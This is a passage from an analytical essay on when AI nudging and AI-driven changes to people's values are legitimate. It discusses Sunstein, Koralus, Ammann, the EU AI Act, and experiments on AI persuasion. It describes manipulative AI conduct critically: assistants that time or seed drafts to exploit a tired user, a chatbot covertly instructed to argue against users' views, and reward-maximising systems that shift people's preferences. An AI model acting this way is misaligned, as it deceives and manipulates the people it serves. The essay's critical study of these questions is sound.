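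The test was supposed to let the person check the architect's work, but that check isn't independent when the nudge also shapes the person's judgement. If the insurer asks Ruth after a year whether she is better off with the drafts, she may say yes because using them has made writing from scratch feel slow. If she had spent that year starting from a blank page, she might have said that she enjoys writing her own letters. Joan's survey answer had a similar weakness, but nobody had closed her club to get that answer.

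Sunstein admits the problem and makes two replies. First, planners in these cases have to look directly at people's welfare, or at what well-informed people choose when required to choose actively. Second, the test still rules out some nudges. If an employer moves the salads to the front of the cafeteria and Gretchen starts eating them, the nudge passes only if she likes salad. He concedes that this may not be very comforting, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother. Sunstein still considers it highly relevant whether people approve afterwards.

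The economist Robert Sugden thinks even this concedes too little. In *Better off, as judged by themselves* (2017), a reply to Sunstein, he argues that nudges change the context in which people judge, and their judgements vary with it, rather than replacing one settled preference with another. Thomas might agree to the operation in the doctor's office, but wish he had refused when, shortly before surgery, he reads a website that stresses the risks. Planners can't use a judgement that depends on the context to decide which context to put him in. They could appeal to what he would want if he were fully informed and made no mistakes, but Sugden sees no psychological evidence that people have such hidden, stable preferences.

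In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) accept that the test gives no single answer for life-changing decisions, because people might be happy either way. They think looking at welfare may settle some of these cases.

If we look at welfare, however, someone other than the chooser does the judging, which the test was meant to prevent. This is less of a problem at work than in private life, because whether Ruth's letters contain mistakes, and whether customers understand them, doesn't depend on her tastes. The insurer can also ask her before it changes the setting, when the drafts haven't yet influenced her opinion.

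### Steering without giving reasons

Suppose Ruth is better off. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued in 2010 that a nudge can still be disrespectful if it exploits flaws in how people decide. The person keeps all the options, but their choice now partly reflects the tactics of the nudge's designer instead of their own assessment. Hausman and Welch did not object in this way to giving people facts and arguments. A calorie label gives a diner a reason to order something else. The drafted letter gives Ruth no reason to think it is better than hers, and works mainly because deleting it means starting again.

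Sunstein replies that most nudges, such as labels, reminders and satnavs, help people whether or not they are biased, and that saying nudges "exploit" biases is loaded language. He counts an influence as manipulative if it subverts people's capacity for rational deliberation, which a reminder about a doctor's appointment doesn't do. But he agrees that defaults work partly through inertia.

Bypassing someone's reasoning is often harmless. Few people want to think about a letter's font, and Ruth would be annoyed if the software made her. The objection is stronger when the person has good reason to think about the choice. Ruth's letter may tell a family that the insurer won't pay for their flooded kitchen, and it is her job to think about that.

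Another philosopher, Luc Bovens, argued in 2009 that nudges of this kind tend to work best when people don't notice them. In his view, a watchful person should be able to spot each use, even if the government has announced that it sometimes uses such techniques. Sunstein answers that secrecy is mostly unnecessary, since studies have found that defaults generally work just as well after people learn about them and the reasons for them. The explanation may even strengthen the effect for some people, because they learn what somebody thinks is best.

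If that is right, an organisation loses little by being open, and one that still prefers secrecy should explain why. But the same evidence suggests that knowing about an influence does little to protect people from it. In *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, Hedrih (2026) reports an experiment on more than 1,500 Americans in which labelling a message as AI-written had no effect on how persuasive it was, although most people believed the label. Openness is still valuable because it lets people complain and ask for something different.

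### Nudges that adjust to each person

A cafeteria has one layout, which everyone there can see. In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung used the word "hypernudge" for steering that uses a stream of data about people to keep adjusting what each of them sees. Ruth's assistant could learn that she accepts more drafts after four o'clock and save the doubtful ones until then. It could also learn that she trusts a draft more after correcting a small mistake, and start leaving mistakes for her to find. Neither trick removes an option, and a colleague at the next desk might be steered in completely different ways.

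There is a respectable case for personalized nudges. Koralus cites research finding that warning labels on sugary drinks barely affect the people they are meant to help, who have trouble with self-control, but put off people who neither need nor like them. A system that could distinguish between these groups could leave the second alone, and Sunstein has suggested using AI this way.

Koralus thinks personalised nudges aren't worth the loss of accountability. If one person sees sugar warnings and another doesn't, they have no shared experience to argue about in public. In the extreme case, everyone gets different nudges and a general notice that their AI may contain some, which would be about as useful as a cookie banner. Crooked Timber's *Nudge and Democracy* (2011) made a similar complaint earlier about ordinary nudges, arguing that Thaler and Sunstein give people no way to correct the experts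 who steer them, so the experts have no systematic way to discover their own mistakes. Personalisation makes this worse because people can't compare the nudges they get, which they would need to do to correct the experts.

### Would an AI that asks questions be better?

Koralus worries more about how societies learn. Most prices and scientific conclusions emerge as large numbers of people try different things, see what happens and adjust, which exposes errors that no central planner would have noticed. If one AI system frames the same decision for millions of people, its assumptions about the world shape what they consider, and they get fewer chances to discover that those assumptions are wrong. For example, when two hundred claims handlers write their own letters, one of them may find that customers ring less often if the letter opens with the amount they will receive. Probably nobody finds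 this out if they all approve the same draft.

People also work out what they care about partly by making decisions. An AI that helps with most of those decisions could therefore shape the standards people use to make them, including when they decide whether to keep using it. Koralus fears that nudging on this scale would turn soft paternalism into "a kind of soft totalitarianism." That seems exaggerated when several assistants compete and their users often ignore them. The phrase better describes a single system that an employer or government controls and people can't easily leave.

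Koralus's alternative is an AI that behaves like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students face the important questions but lets them reach their own conclusions. The goal is what Koralus calls erotetic equilibrium, a state in which someone's judgement would stay the same whichever relevant questions they considered. Suppose someone hurriedly ordering dinner on an app picks fish and vegetables, and would pick the same after an hour's thought. If the app shows what is popular nearby, they may order that instead for fear of missing out, which isn't a reason they would stand by. An AI could also change their mind by raising a question they would want to consider, and the new view would still be their own.

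Ruth's assistant could ask her whether the leak was sudden or had gone on for months, because the policy covers only sudden leaks. It would then leave her to decide and write the letter herself.

But somebody has to choose the questions. If the assistant asked Ruth only about possible reasons to refuse a claim, she would refuse more claims, even though it had told her nothing false and recommended nothing. Koralus sees this difficulty and notes that sophists, who argue to win, can look much like philosophers. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Vice-Chancellor’s Colloquium on AI Keynote Lecture*, Koralus went further and said that no fixed sequence of questions identifies someone as a philosopher. Philosophers differ from sophists in their aim, which has to be a shared search for truth, and an AI may need considerable autonomy to have that aim.

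Users can see the questions but not the aim behind them. Koralus also wants the system to be highly personalised, so two people who suspected that it was leading them would again have little in common to compare. The proposal escapes the original objection only because it also requires that users own and control their assistants, keep their conversations private and can choose between competing sets of questions. These requirements matter more than the questions do. An assistant that gave blunt recommendations but was under Ruth's control would threaten her independence less than a Socratic one that the insurer had tuned.

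Questioning can also unsettle people without improving their judgement. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which researchers told an AI either to strengthen or to weaken people's political views. The conversations made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, and there was no evidence that the AI could make them more confident. This is only a hint about AI tutors, since that AI wasn't trying to be a good one, but a tutor who only makes students less sure of everything hasn't brought them to equilibrium.

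### How well does steering work?

Most of these worries are less urgent if nudges hardly work. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of nudges and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small to medium. But journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues corrected the same data for this bias, the average fell to 0.04, and they couldn't rule out zero. The results varied widely between studies, so some nudges probably work well even if the typical one does very little.

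AI systems can now also argue very well. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and were paid to prepare. In text conversations about British policy, the debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points out of 100, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a human.

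Coaching from the AI that had beaten the debaters didn't close the gap, but limiting the AI to human typing speed and message length did. This suggests that its advantage came from the amount of information it could produce. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed, compared with about 12 under the limits. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart.

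The AI was also better at persuading people to give money. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and had either an AI or a professional canvasser ask them to donate it to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something neutral, the canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person and the AI about 21 pence more. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, however, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. A few months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

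In these experiments, researchers paid people to sit through a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

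The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, while the one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader set of three questions, the covert effect was barely statistically significant and about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the participants in the covert group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% still never saw a mention. But those who saw more of the arguments were no more persuaded. Compared with users of the ordinary version, the covert group was slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they hadn't used it any less.

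### Does it matter that the open method worked better?

Velez and colleagues did not test whether honesty itself makes a chatbot more persuasive. The open chatbot typically spent 212 words of a conversation on basic income and the covert one 54, and the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it could fade. They cancelled a planned follow-up, so nobody knows how large the gap between the two chatbots' effects would have been a month later. A covert chatbot that got as much of people's attention might have been more persuasive, but it would also have been easier to detect.

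Still, covert influence achieved very little in this experiment and made the chatbot less popular, so an organisation with a good case would have done better to make it openly. This weakens one excuse a health service might give for influencing people covertly, which is that they would ignore open advice.

Covert steering isn't acceptable just because it is weak. The participants had agreed to join a study that might expose them to persuasion, but ordinary users of a commercial assistant haven't. If a company secretly set their assistant to argue with them, they could fairly object even if it changed nobody's mind, just as someone could object to a friend who was secretly paid by a lobbyist.

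Openness doesn't make persuasion legitimate by itself either. The open chatbot argued for basic income with its opponents and against it with its supporters, so the goal was to change people's minds rather than to find out who was right, which makes the chatbot a sophist in Koralus's terms. Together with the finding that people can't pick out false claims, this suggests that a rule against hidden influence would miss open influence, which is more powerful. People also need some assurance that what the AI tells them is true, and they can't provide it for themselves during a conversation.

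The weak covert effect is also less reassuring about habits than about opinions. The chatbot could act only when people mentioned money or jobs, but Ruth sees a draft every time she opens a claim, and she can accept it without changing her mind about anything.

### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some kinds of steering. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive, techniques, but only under certain conditions. The technique must materially distort people's behaviour, or be intended to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and this must cause significant harm to them or someone else, or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to their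 age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2025.

Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, complained that the draft Act protected people's behaviour but ignored their preferences. They argued that a system that learns what people like and adapts to it also changes what they like, and that this change may not affect their behaviour until much later. They wanted the Act to ban AI systems that purposefully and materially distort people's preferences.

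The lawmakers didn't adopt this proposal, and the final text still refers to behaviour and decisions. The ban could cover a harmful decision even if the system had altered the person's preferences long before, but someone would have to prove the connection, perhaps years later. If a system changed what people wanted and no serious harm followed, the ban wouldn't apply, however much they objected to the change.

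There is a decent argument for keeping the law focused on harm rather than on changes in preference. Franklin and colleagues define a preference as any mental process, conscious or not, that produces a liking or disliking. Advertisers, novelists and teachers all try to change preferences in this sense. Their proposal covers only purposeful manipulation, but a court would still have to decide what someone's undistorted preferences were, and Sugden doubts that there is always an answer. Harm is easier to establish. The drawback is that the law does very little to address changes people come to like.

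### An assistant designed to be relied on

The insurer's original setting does fairly well on most of these tests. Ruth can see the draft and delete it easily, and everyone in the office is treated the same way. The insurer could fix much of the remaining problem by telling staff why it made the change. The version that saves doubtful drafts for late afternoon is much worse, because it works by catching Ruth when she is least able to think, and even a watchful employee would struggle to discover it. European law might not stop it, although the harm to customers would count if it led her to refuse valid claims.

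Even the original setting has a problem that a salad bar doesn't, because approving drafts for a year may leave Ruth less able to judge whether they are any good, whereas eating salad for a year leaves Gretchen as able as ever to judge whether she likes it. The Polish endoscopists who got used to AI may have lost some of their skill in the same way. If so, Ruth's approval becomes weaker evidence that the drafts are good the longer the nudge has worked. An organisation that steers people towards relying on AI therefore can't use their later satisfaction as its main defence. It needs independent evidence, such as regular checks of the drafts against letters that staff write unaided.

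It also needs a better aim than reliance. Luke already wanted to take his pills when the text messages started, but hardly anyone starts a job wanting to depend on software. Ruth may well want to finish on time and make fewer mistakes. If the drafts help her do that, the insurer can say so and measure it. If they don't, relying on them more is bad for her and for the customers.

Sugden suggests finding out whether people want help with self-control by offering them ways to restrain themselves and seeing how many accept. For example, some online gamblers can press a button to lock themselves out of their accounts. The insurer could similarly drop the default and have each handler choose, at the start of every month, between a draft, a list of questions and a blank page. Ruth might ask for drafts on simple claims and a blank page whenever she is about to refuse a claim. If most of her colleagues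 choose drafts for everything, the insurer has lost very little by asking. If they don't, they probably accepted many of the earlier drafts just because they hadn't bothered to delete them.

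## When is it legitimate for AI to change what people value?

Ruth's insurer can check her letters for mistakes without first asking what she cares about, but there is no similarly neutral way to check whether a change in values is for the better. Suppose Owen used to spend most evenings with friends and now spends them scrolling through a feed that an AI system arranges for him. He would once have said that he had lost something important, but now he thinks he used to waste his evenings in noisy pubs. Both judgements are sincere, and if we ask Owen which is right, we learn only which values he has now.

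### Becoming someone who wants something else

In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that Dracula gives someone a single chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already accepted love their new lives but say that only a vampire can understand why. Paul wonders how much their word is worth, partly because Dracula's bite may have changed what they want. Paul would call this experience transformative because it teaches people something they can't learn any other way and changes what they care about most.

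Having a child can be transformative too. People can't decide by comparing life as a parent with life without children, since they have to become parents to find out what it's like, and by then they will be judging as parents. Paul proposes that they choose for the sake of discovery instead. In *Transformative Experience*, a review of Paul's book of the same name, Bykvist (2015) explains that such a choice can be rational if people value finding out what the new life is like, whether it is good or bad.

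Some critics think Paul exaggerates how little people know beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports Harman's argument that caring for a much younger sibling gives people some idea of parenthood, and Arpaly's that the real problem is our weak imaginations. It also discusses love, which is closer to Owen's case. A single coffee or dinner with someone doesn't transform a person, but after decades together their wishes and plans may be quite different.

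Owen likewise never faced a choice between two lives, only between going out and watching another video. He didn't set out to discover anything, so Paul's answer can't justify what happened to him. If discovery were enough to justify the changes that others make to us, Dracula would be justified in biting people in their sleep, because they would learn from it.

Another philosopher, Agnes Callard, writes about people who change their own values on purpose. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard (2017) recalls starting a doctorate in classics with only a vague idea of what was good about a classicist's life. After translating thousands of pages and traveling to Rome to speak Latin, she was starting to see its value. She calls this aspiration, and contrasts it with self-cultivation, in which people change to serve values they already have. For example, she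 gave up vegetarianism because relatives in Hungary kept cooking meat and being a good guest already mattered to her.

Aspiration is harder to explain than self-cultivation, in which a person's existing values already support the change. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) argues that people can't acquire a new value just by approving of it, because they can only approve of what they already value. She therefore gives authority to the later self, who already has the new value. The aspirant "looks up to that self" and tries to understand her. Parents and teachers can help, but they "assist, rather than substitute for" the aspirant's own work.

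A cult could use the same argument about authority, telling recruits that they will understand everything once they have become who they are meant to be. Callard doesn't try to rule this out, and the 2017 essay assumes that the changes it discusses are for the better. The account's distinction between helping with someone's work and replacing it is more useful for judging AI.

### Three people who came to love jazz

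Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a 2023 series of posts, builds on that distinction. Ammann asks only whether the process that produced someone's new values was legitimate, not whether those values are better than the old ones. Political philosophers judge institutions by their procedures in much the same way.

Ammann compares three people. Daniel dozed through parts of a jazz concert but suspects that his friend, who loves jazz, has noticed something he hasn't. He spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, and slowly comes to love the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love the music. Finley has no particular opinion about jazz until a recommender system shows Finley many videos about its joys. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed and has started going to concerts and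 reading books about jazz.

All three now love jazz, so the value itself can't explain why Elsa's case is troubling and Daniel's isn't. Ammann suggests two differences. Daniel directed the change himself, and he could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any point, an ability we can call course-correction. Elsa may have chosen to go to her first meeting, but the cult then exploited her psychology to keep her from directing or correcting the change.

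Ammann considers Finley's case mixed. Finley had no idea that jazz might be worth loving and watched the videos passively. The recommender was probably designed more to make its company money than to broaden Finley's horizons, and such systems can make people watch compulsively. But nobody drugged Finley, and a recommender has much less control over people than a cult does.

Separating the two tests may tell us more about Finley. Many harmless passions begin by accident, as when a child hears a neighbour practising the piano, so it can't matter much that Finley wasn't looking for jazz. Course-correction seems more important, but the story leaves out the facts it depends on. If Finley noticed the pattern and could have ended it by pressing a "not interested" button, the change looks fairly legitimate. If the button did nothing, or if Finley had tried to cut down and couldn't, the change looks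 much more like Elsa's.

One reader of the posts objected that people might endorse a change that they can't halt midway, like crossing a hanging bridge on which it would be dangerous to stop. Such a change might be acceptable despite failing Ammann's test if both the present person and a wiser, better-informed version of them would approve of the end result. Ammann found this appealing but doubted that each person has a single wiser self to consult, or that we could know what it would approve. Ammann also accepted that the test will sometimes rule out good outcomes, such as pressing a magic button that made everyone peaceful, unless people could somehow back out.

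Parenthood is a stronger example than the bridge because it is real. It changes people's values irreversibly, but hardly anyone thinks this makes it illegitimate. The ability to correct course therefore can't be necessary for every legitimate change. Perhaps people can give up that ability if they choose to, knowing they can't go back. This exception does little to help AI companies, though. Unlike parenthood, using an app can be paused, so a company that makes its app hard to stop using is itself taking away the chance to correct course.

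Another reader thought that people's deepest values should never change, and that what Ammann calls value change is only a change in the means to those values. Daniel, for instance, may always have loved beauty and found a new source of it. But we could describe Elsa the same way, so the distinction doesn't help us decide whose change to prevent. The reader also conceded that real people aren't coherent enough to have fixed values of this kind.

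### Scoring Owen's evenings

Engineers often train an AI system to maximise a reward function, a rule that scores each outcome. When the function represents what a person wants, they usually assume it doesn't change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) drops this assumption. It starts from a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a system that acts, finds itself in a new situation and acts again. It then adds a variable, θ, for everything in a person's state of mind that affects how they score outcomes, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions.

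At each step, the AI system's action affects both the next situation and the next θ. The system can therefore get a higher score either by giving people more of what they want or by changing θ so that they want what it is giving them.

Suppose an evening with friends is worth 10 by Owen's old values and 3 by his new ones, while an evening on the feed is worth 4 by his old values and 12 by his new ones. If the AI system does nothing, he sees his friends. If it tempts him onto the feed once, he has the new values permanently from the next evening. His totals over thirty evenings depend on whether we use his old values or his new ones.

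| Values used to score the evenings | Friends every evening | Feed every evening |
|---|---|---|
| Old values throughout | 300 | 120 |
| New values throughout | 90 | 360 |
| The values he has on each evening | 300 | 352 |
| The values he has at the end | 300 | 360 |

In the third row, Owen still has his old values on his first evening on the feed, so he scores it at 4. He scores the other 29 evenings at 12. Seeing friends is better by his old values, and the feed is better by his new ones. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when, as here, no plan is best by every set of values the person might come to have.

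Existing ways of training AI often follow one of the rows without anyone having decided that it is the right one. A recommender that learns from clicks roughly follows the third row, since people click on what they want at that moment. A chatbot trained on people's ratings of its finished answers is closer to the fourth. Both rows favour the feed, and the fourth especially favours manipulation because it ignores what people wanted at the start.

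Stopping the system from planning far ahead isn't a reliable safeguard. It would work in the third row, where tempting Owen onto the feed scores higher only if the system plans for at least five evenings. Over five evenings, the feed scores 52 points and his friends score 50. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases with two sets of values and no way to return to the first. If people can satisfy the new values better on average than the old ones, a system that scores each moment by current values and plans far enough ahead will always change them. But in the fourth row, the feed scores higher even over a single evening, by 12 to 10. Short-sighted systems can also influence people in other ways, such as through clickbait, which gets attention today and reduces trust later.

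Always scoring by the old values would protect Owen, but it would fail someone like Derek, a character whom Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that scored by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep encouraging him, however miserable he was.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including these, and find that each either encourages influence people may not want or is too cautious to be of much use. The most interesting is their own cautious rule, which allows the AI system to follow a plan only if the result is no worse than doing nothing by any set of values the person might come to have. In symbols, a plan π passes if EU(π) ≥ EU(inaction) for every θ, where θ is one such set of values and EU is the expected total score under θ. Among the plans that pass,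 the system picks one that it can't improve by one set of values without making it worse by another.

In Owen's case, this rule only allows the app to leave him alone. He loses 6 points by his old values every evening he spends on the feed, and nothing the feed gives him afterwards can make up for it. The rule isn't always this strict. It would allow the app to suggest a concert with the same friends, worth 11 by his old values and 4 by his new ones, because that beats an ordinary evening with them by both standards. Carroll and colleagues accept that many situations may leave no such options, and suggest that this may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system, which seems a fair question about an app whose business depends on taking up people's evenings.

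But the rule would also stop an AI tutor from helping Daniel, whose case is the clearest example of a legitimate change. Judged by his original tastes, several weeks of attentive listening would be boring, so the plan fails. The rule goes wrong because the figures contain no information about how the change happens. If the second activity were practising the violin, which Owen had asked an AI tutor to help him learn to love, every number in the table could stay the same. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story with identical mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. This is good evidence for Ammann's approach, because if two cases can have the same scores but deserve different verdicts, the verdict has to depend partly on the process.

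### Does it help if people approve afterwards?

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think an AI system that followed the cautious rule would often do nothing, because doing nothing always passes. They regard influence on people's preferences as natural and unavoidable, and would rather set limits on it. In their model, preferences have several layers, from passing wants through practical goals and personal commitments to lasting values. The AI system tries to improve a person's wellbeing, which it can only estimate, within five limits.

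Three of these concern the person's preferences. Inner coherence limits how much conflict the system may cause between layers of preference, for example by strengthening Owen's wish for easy entertainment until it displaces his commitment to his friends. Reflective endorsement requires that the person, looking back afterward, doesn't wish the process had gone differently. Bounded influence limits how far and how fast preferences can move compared with what would have happened without the system. For an AI tutor, the comparison might be lessons with a human tutor.

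The other two concern what the person believes and can do. Epistemic integrity requires the system not to worsen people's factual mistakes when those mistakes affect what they want. Empowerment under uncertainty requires it to keep more of a person's options open when it is less sure what they want.

Later endorsement has the same weakness as Thaler and Sunstein's test of whether people judge themselves better off, because a successful manipulator can pass both tests. If Elsa's cult succeeds, she will be glad she joined, and Owen will warmly endorse the change in his values because he will judge it by his new ones. Later endorsement is still worth keeping as a test because it catches clumsy manipulators, whose victims come to regret the change, but it can't show that a change was legitimate.

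Kanwal and Tran offer endorsement as one of several limits, and the others might rule out bad changes that endorsement allows. Requiring epistemic integrity would rule out a cult that lied, though probably not one that relied on drugs and group singing. A cap on speed would rule out a sudden conversion. But a cult that took three years could stay under the cap, while an AI tutor that showed Daniel what he was missing in three weeks might exceed it.

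Judging people by their inner coherence could even favour the wrong person. Callard describes aspirants as torn between the outlook they are trying to acquire and the one they are trying to leave behind. Halfway through his listening, Daniel would presumably show that conflict, while a thoroughly converted cult member might show none. A system that tried to minimise inner conflict would have a reason to talk Daniel out of his project.

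Empowerment does better, because a cult closes off its members' options and Daniel kept all of his. It is also the limit closest to Ammann's idea of course-correction, but it is the only one of the five for which Kanwal and Tran give no formula. They acknowledge that much else is undecided, including how to measure conflict between layers, where to set the caps, and what baseline to compare the system's influence with. They warn that using no intervention as the baseline works badly when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

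Kanwal and Tran mention that one could ask for endorsement over a period instead of only at the end. This would make manipulation harder, but perhaps not hard enough. Finley probably enjoyed each video and would have said so at any point. A manipulator would have more trouble getting endorsement from the person as they were before the change. Asking that person about the result brings back Paul's problem, since they can't know what the new life would be like, but they can say what they think of the method.

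### Preferences about being changed

Before installing the app, Owen might say that he doesn't mind his tastes changing, as long as he knows what is changing them and can turn it off. He can say this without knowing what his new tastes would be. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that such wishes deserve more attention. They distinguish preferences about how one's preferences form, like Owen's, from meta-preferences about which preferences to have, such as a wish to be rid of one's sexist instincts. They think any ethical account of preference change needs both, because people can dislike how they came by a preference even if they like having it.

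Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their model, which scores outcomes but has no direct way to score a change in values. If it did, an AI tutor could distinguish Daniel, who wants help changing his taste, from someone who doesn't. Helping Daniel would then count as satisfying a wish he already had, despite the boring weeks.

Many philosophers and economists would instead go by what a person would want if they were calm, well informed and had time to think. Franklin and colleagues reply that choosing these conditions already depends on meta-preferences. Some people feel most themselves when they are excited or in love, and an AI system that waited for them to calm down would be favoring their calm preferences over the ones they have when they feel most themselves.

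Meta-preferences have problems too. They can be weak, and Franklin and colleagues say that a weak one shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Few people have detailed views on how a recommender should be allowed to affect them. An AI system can also change people's meta-preferences, just as Elsa's cult would surely teach her to welcome its methods. So a company shouldn't rely on permission that someone gave only after its system had started to change them. But if only permission given beforehand counts, people can never change their minds about how they want to change.

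Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, finds the same dilemma in personalised AI advisers, which would help people live by their own values. An adviser can "drop anchor" by keeping to its user's original values, or "chase the horizon" by following what the user wants now. Lang imagines an adviser that keeps two models of the user, one as they are and one as they hope to become, and gives advice that should narrow the gap.

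Suppose a user who hopes to give up meat asks an AI adviser whether to eat the meat dish a generous host has cooked. The adviser can't tell from the question whether the user's resolve is weakening or their values are changing. An adviser that always held people to their earlier goals would have told Callard in Hungary to refuse the food, although Callard had good reasons to accept it. But if the adviser treated whatever people did as what they valued, it would approve of any lapse as soon as it happened.

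Lang's solution is an adviser that reasons with its user. It would point out when their behaviour doesn't match their stated values, ask which of the two they want to revise, and expect better reasons for a dramatic reversal than for a small change. The user still makes the decision. This fits Callard's idea that helpers should assist with the work, and it gives people regular chances to correct course.

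It also demands a lot of the adviser, which Lang says would have to be a competent partner across the whole of philosophy. The adviser could also steer its user by choosing when to ask for reasons, as Koralus's questioning AI could. It should at least hold changes to the user's values that benefit its maker to the same standard as changes that cost its maker money.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader proposal. It argues that preferences shift too much to be a suitable target for a general-purpose assistant, which should instead meet standards for a good assistant, negotiated by the people it affects. We already think about teachers this way. A good music teacher changes what pupils love, and we judge the teacher less by what pupils prefer on any particular day than by whether the teacher was honest, encouraged questions and let them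 leave. Under negotiated standards, Owen also wouldn't have to foresee every way an app might change him.

### When AI keeps people as they are

An AI system could avoid all these complaints by never encouraging anyone to change, but that also has dangers. Ammann's *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* says that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. If an assistant had known Callard's tastes at twenty and chosen everything she read to match them, she might never have found out what classics had to offer.

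Ammann describes one way this could happen, called value collapse. When an institution turns a value into an explicit measure, people notice what the measure covers and overlook the rest, much as Winner's pupils practised for the squares. AI could make this worse by applying the measure more thoroughly. A person reading job applications may come across an unusual candidate and realise that the firm has been looking for the wrong thing. Software that ranks applications by the firm's existing criteria would put that candidate near the bottom, and the firm would not learn that its criteria were wrong.

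The same could happen with one person's values. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns at the outset what Charlie wants and tries to satisfy those wants in every later conversation. If Charlie at first approves of some unhealthy habits of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, although he would otherwise have come to question them. Periodically updating the chatbot's record of what he wants might not help, because by then he may sincerely say that he wants more of the same.

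*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, July 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses a mathematical model to study how this could happen. The model simulates 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant. Each person's values are a point in a 60-dimensional space. The assistant has its own estimate of that point, which it updates by averaging in the person's latest values. Another point, which drifts over time, represents the values that would serve the person best in current conditions.

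At each step, people's values shift a little towards those that conditions favour, towards their neighbours' values, and at random. They also shift towards the assistant's estimate of them. This last pull is the important one because the estimate is always somewhat out of date, so the assistant draws people back towards values they used to hold.

The stronger that pull, the further people fell behind changing conditions, the worse they did, and the longer they took to recover from sudden shocks. In one extreme test, a population with a weak pull (0.1 in the model's units) recovered quickly, while one with a strong pull (0.5) stayed badly adapted and kept using its assistants heavily. People in the model stop using an assistant when it no longer matches their values, but here the assistants and their users had fallen behind together. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. An assistant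 that flatters its users makes the trap harder to escape because it hides any mismatch from them.

Tomašev and colleagues derive how far a single person lags behind steadily changing conditions. Their formula implies that an assistant multiplies this lag by 1 + α/λ, where α is the strength of its pull on the person and λ is how quickly it updates its estimate of them. With both at the default of 0.1, the assistant doubles the lag. Raising α to 0.4 makes the lag five times what it would be without an assistant, but raising λ to 0.4 as well brings it back to double. The mismatch between the person and the assistant's estimate doesn't depend on α, so an assistant that holds someone back a lot seems to fit them just as well as one that hardly does.

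These results follow largely from the assumptions. Anything that always pulls people towards their past will slow them down, and the model has no assistant that introduces anyone to something new. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but they acknowledge that this usage is unusual and that α really measures influence. So the model doesn't show that respecting people's present values is harmful. An assistant could carry out Owen's requests exactly and still have little effect on what he wants next.

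Under the model, people also succeed when their values fit their conditions, an idea similar to the motto of the Chicago fair. If society came to reward spending evenings on the feed, Owen's old loyalty to his friends would count as a failure to adapt. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical claims and that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity. A person may be glad not to adapt to a change for the worse, and an assistant that remembered their earlier values could help them resist it.

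Still, the model shows a real cost of holding to someone's earlier values, and its remedy is to update faster. But fast updating can also lead an assistant to follow every apparent change in what someone wants. If Owen stays in for three Fridays in a row, a fast-updating assistant may conclude that he now prefers the feed and stop mentioning his friends. A slow one may keep suggesting the pub for months after he has lost interest in it. Neither can tell from his behaviour why he is staying in, so a good assistant would ask him before revising its view of what he values. He might say that he has gone off pubs, or that the feed has become hard to put down and he would like help with that. Or he might say that his closest friend has moved away and he is lonely, in which case his values haven't changed.

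## Should people adapt where the AI judges better than they do?

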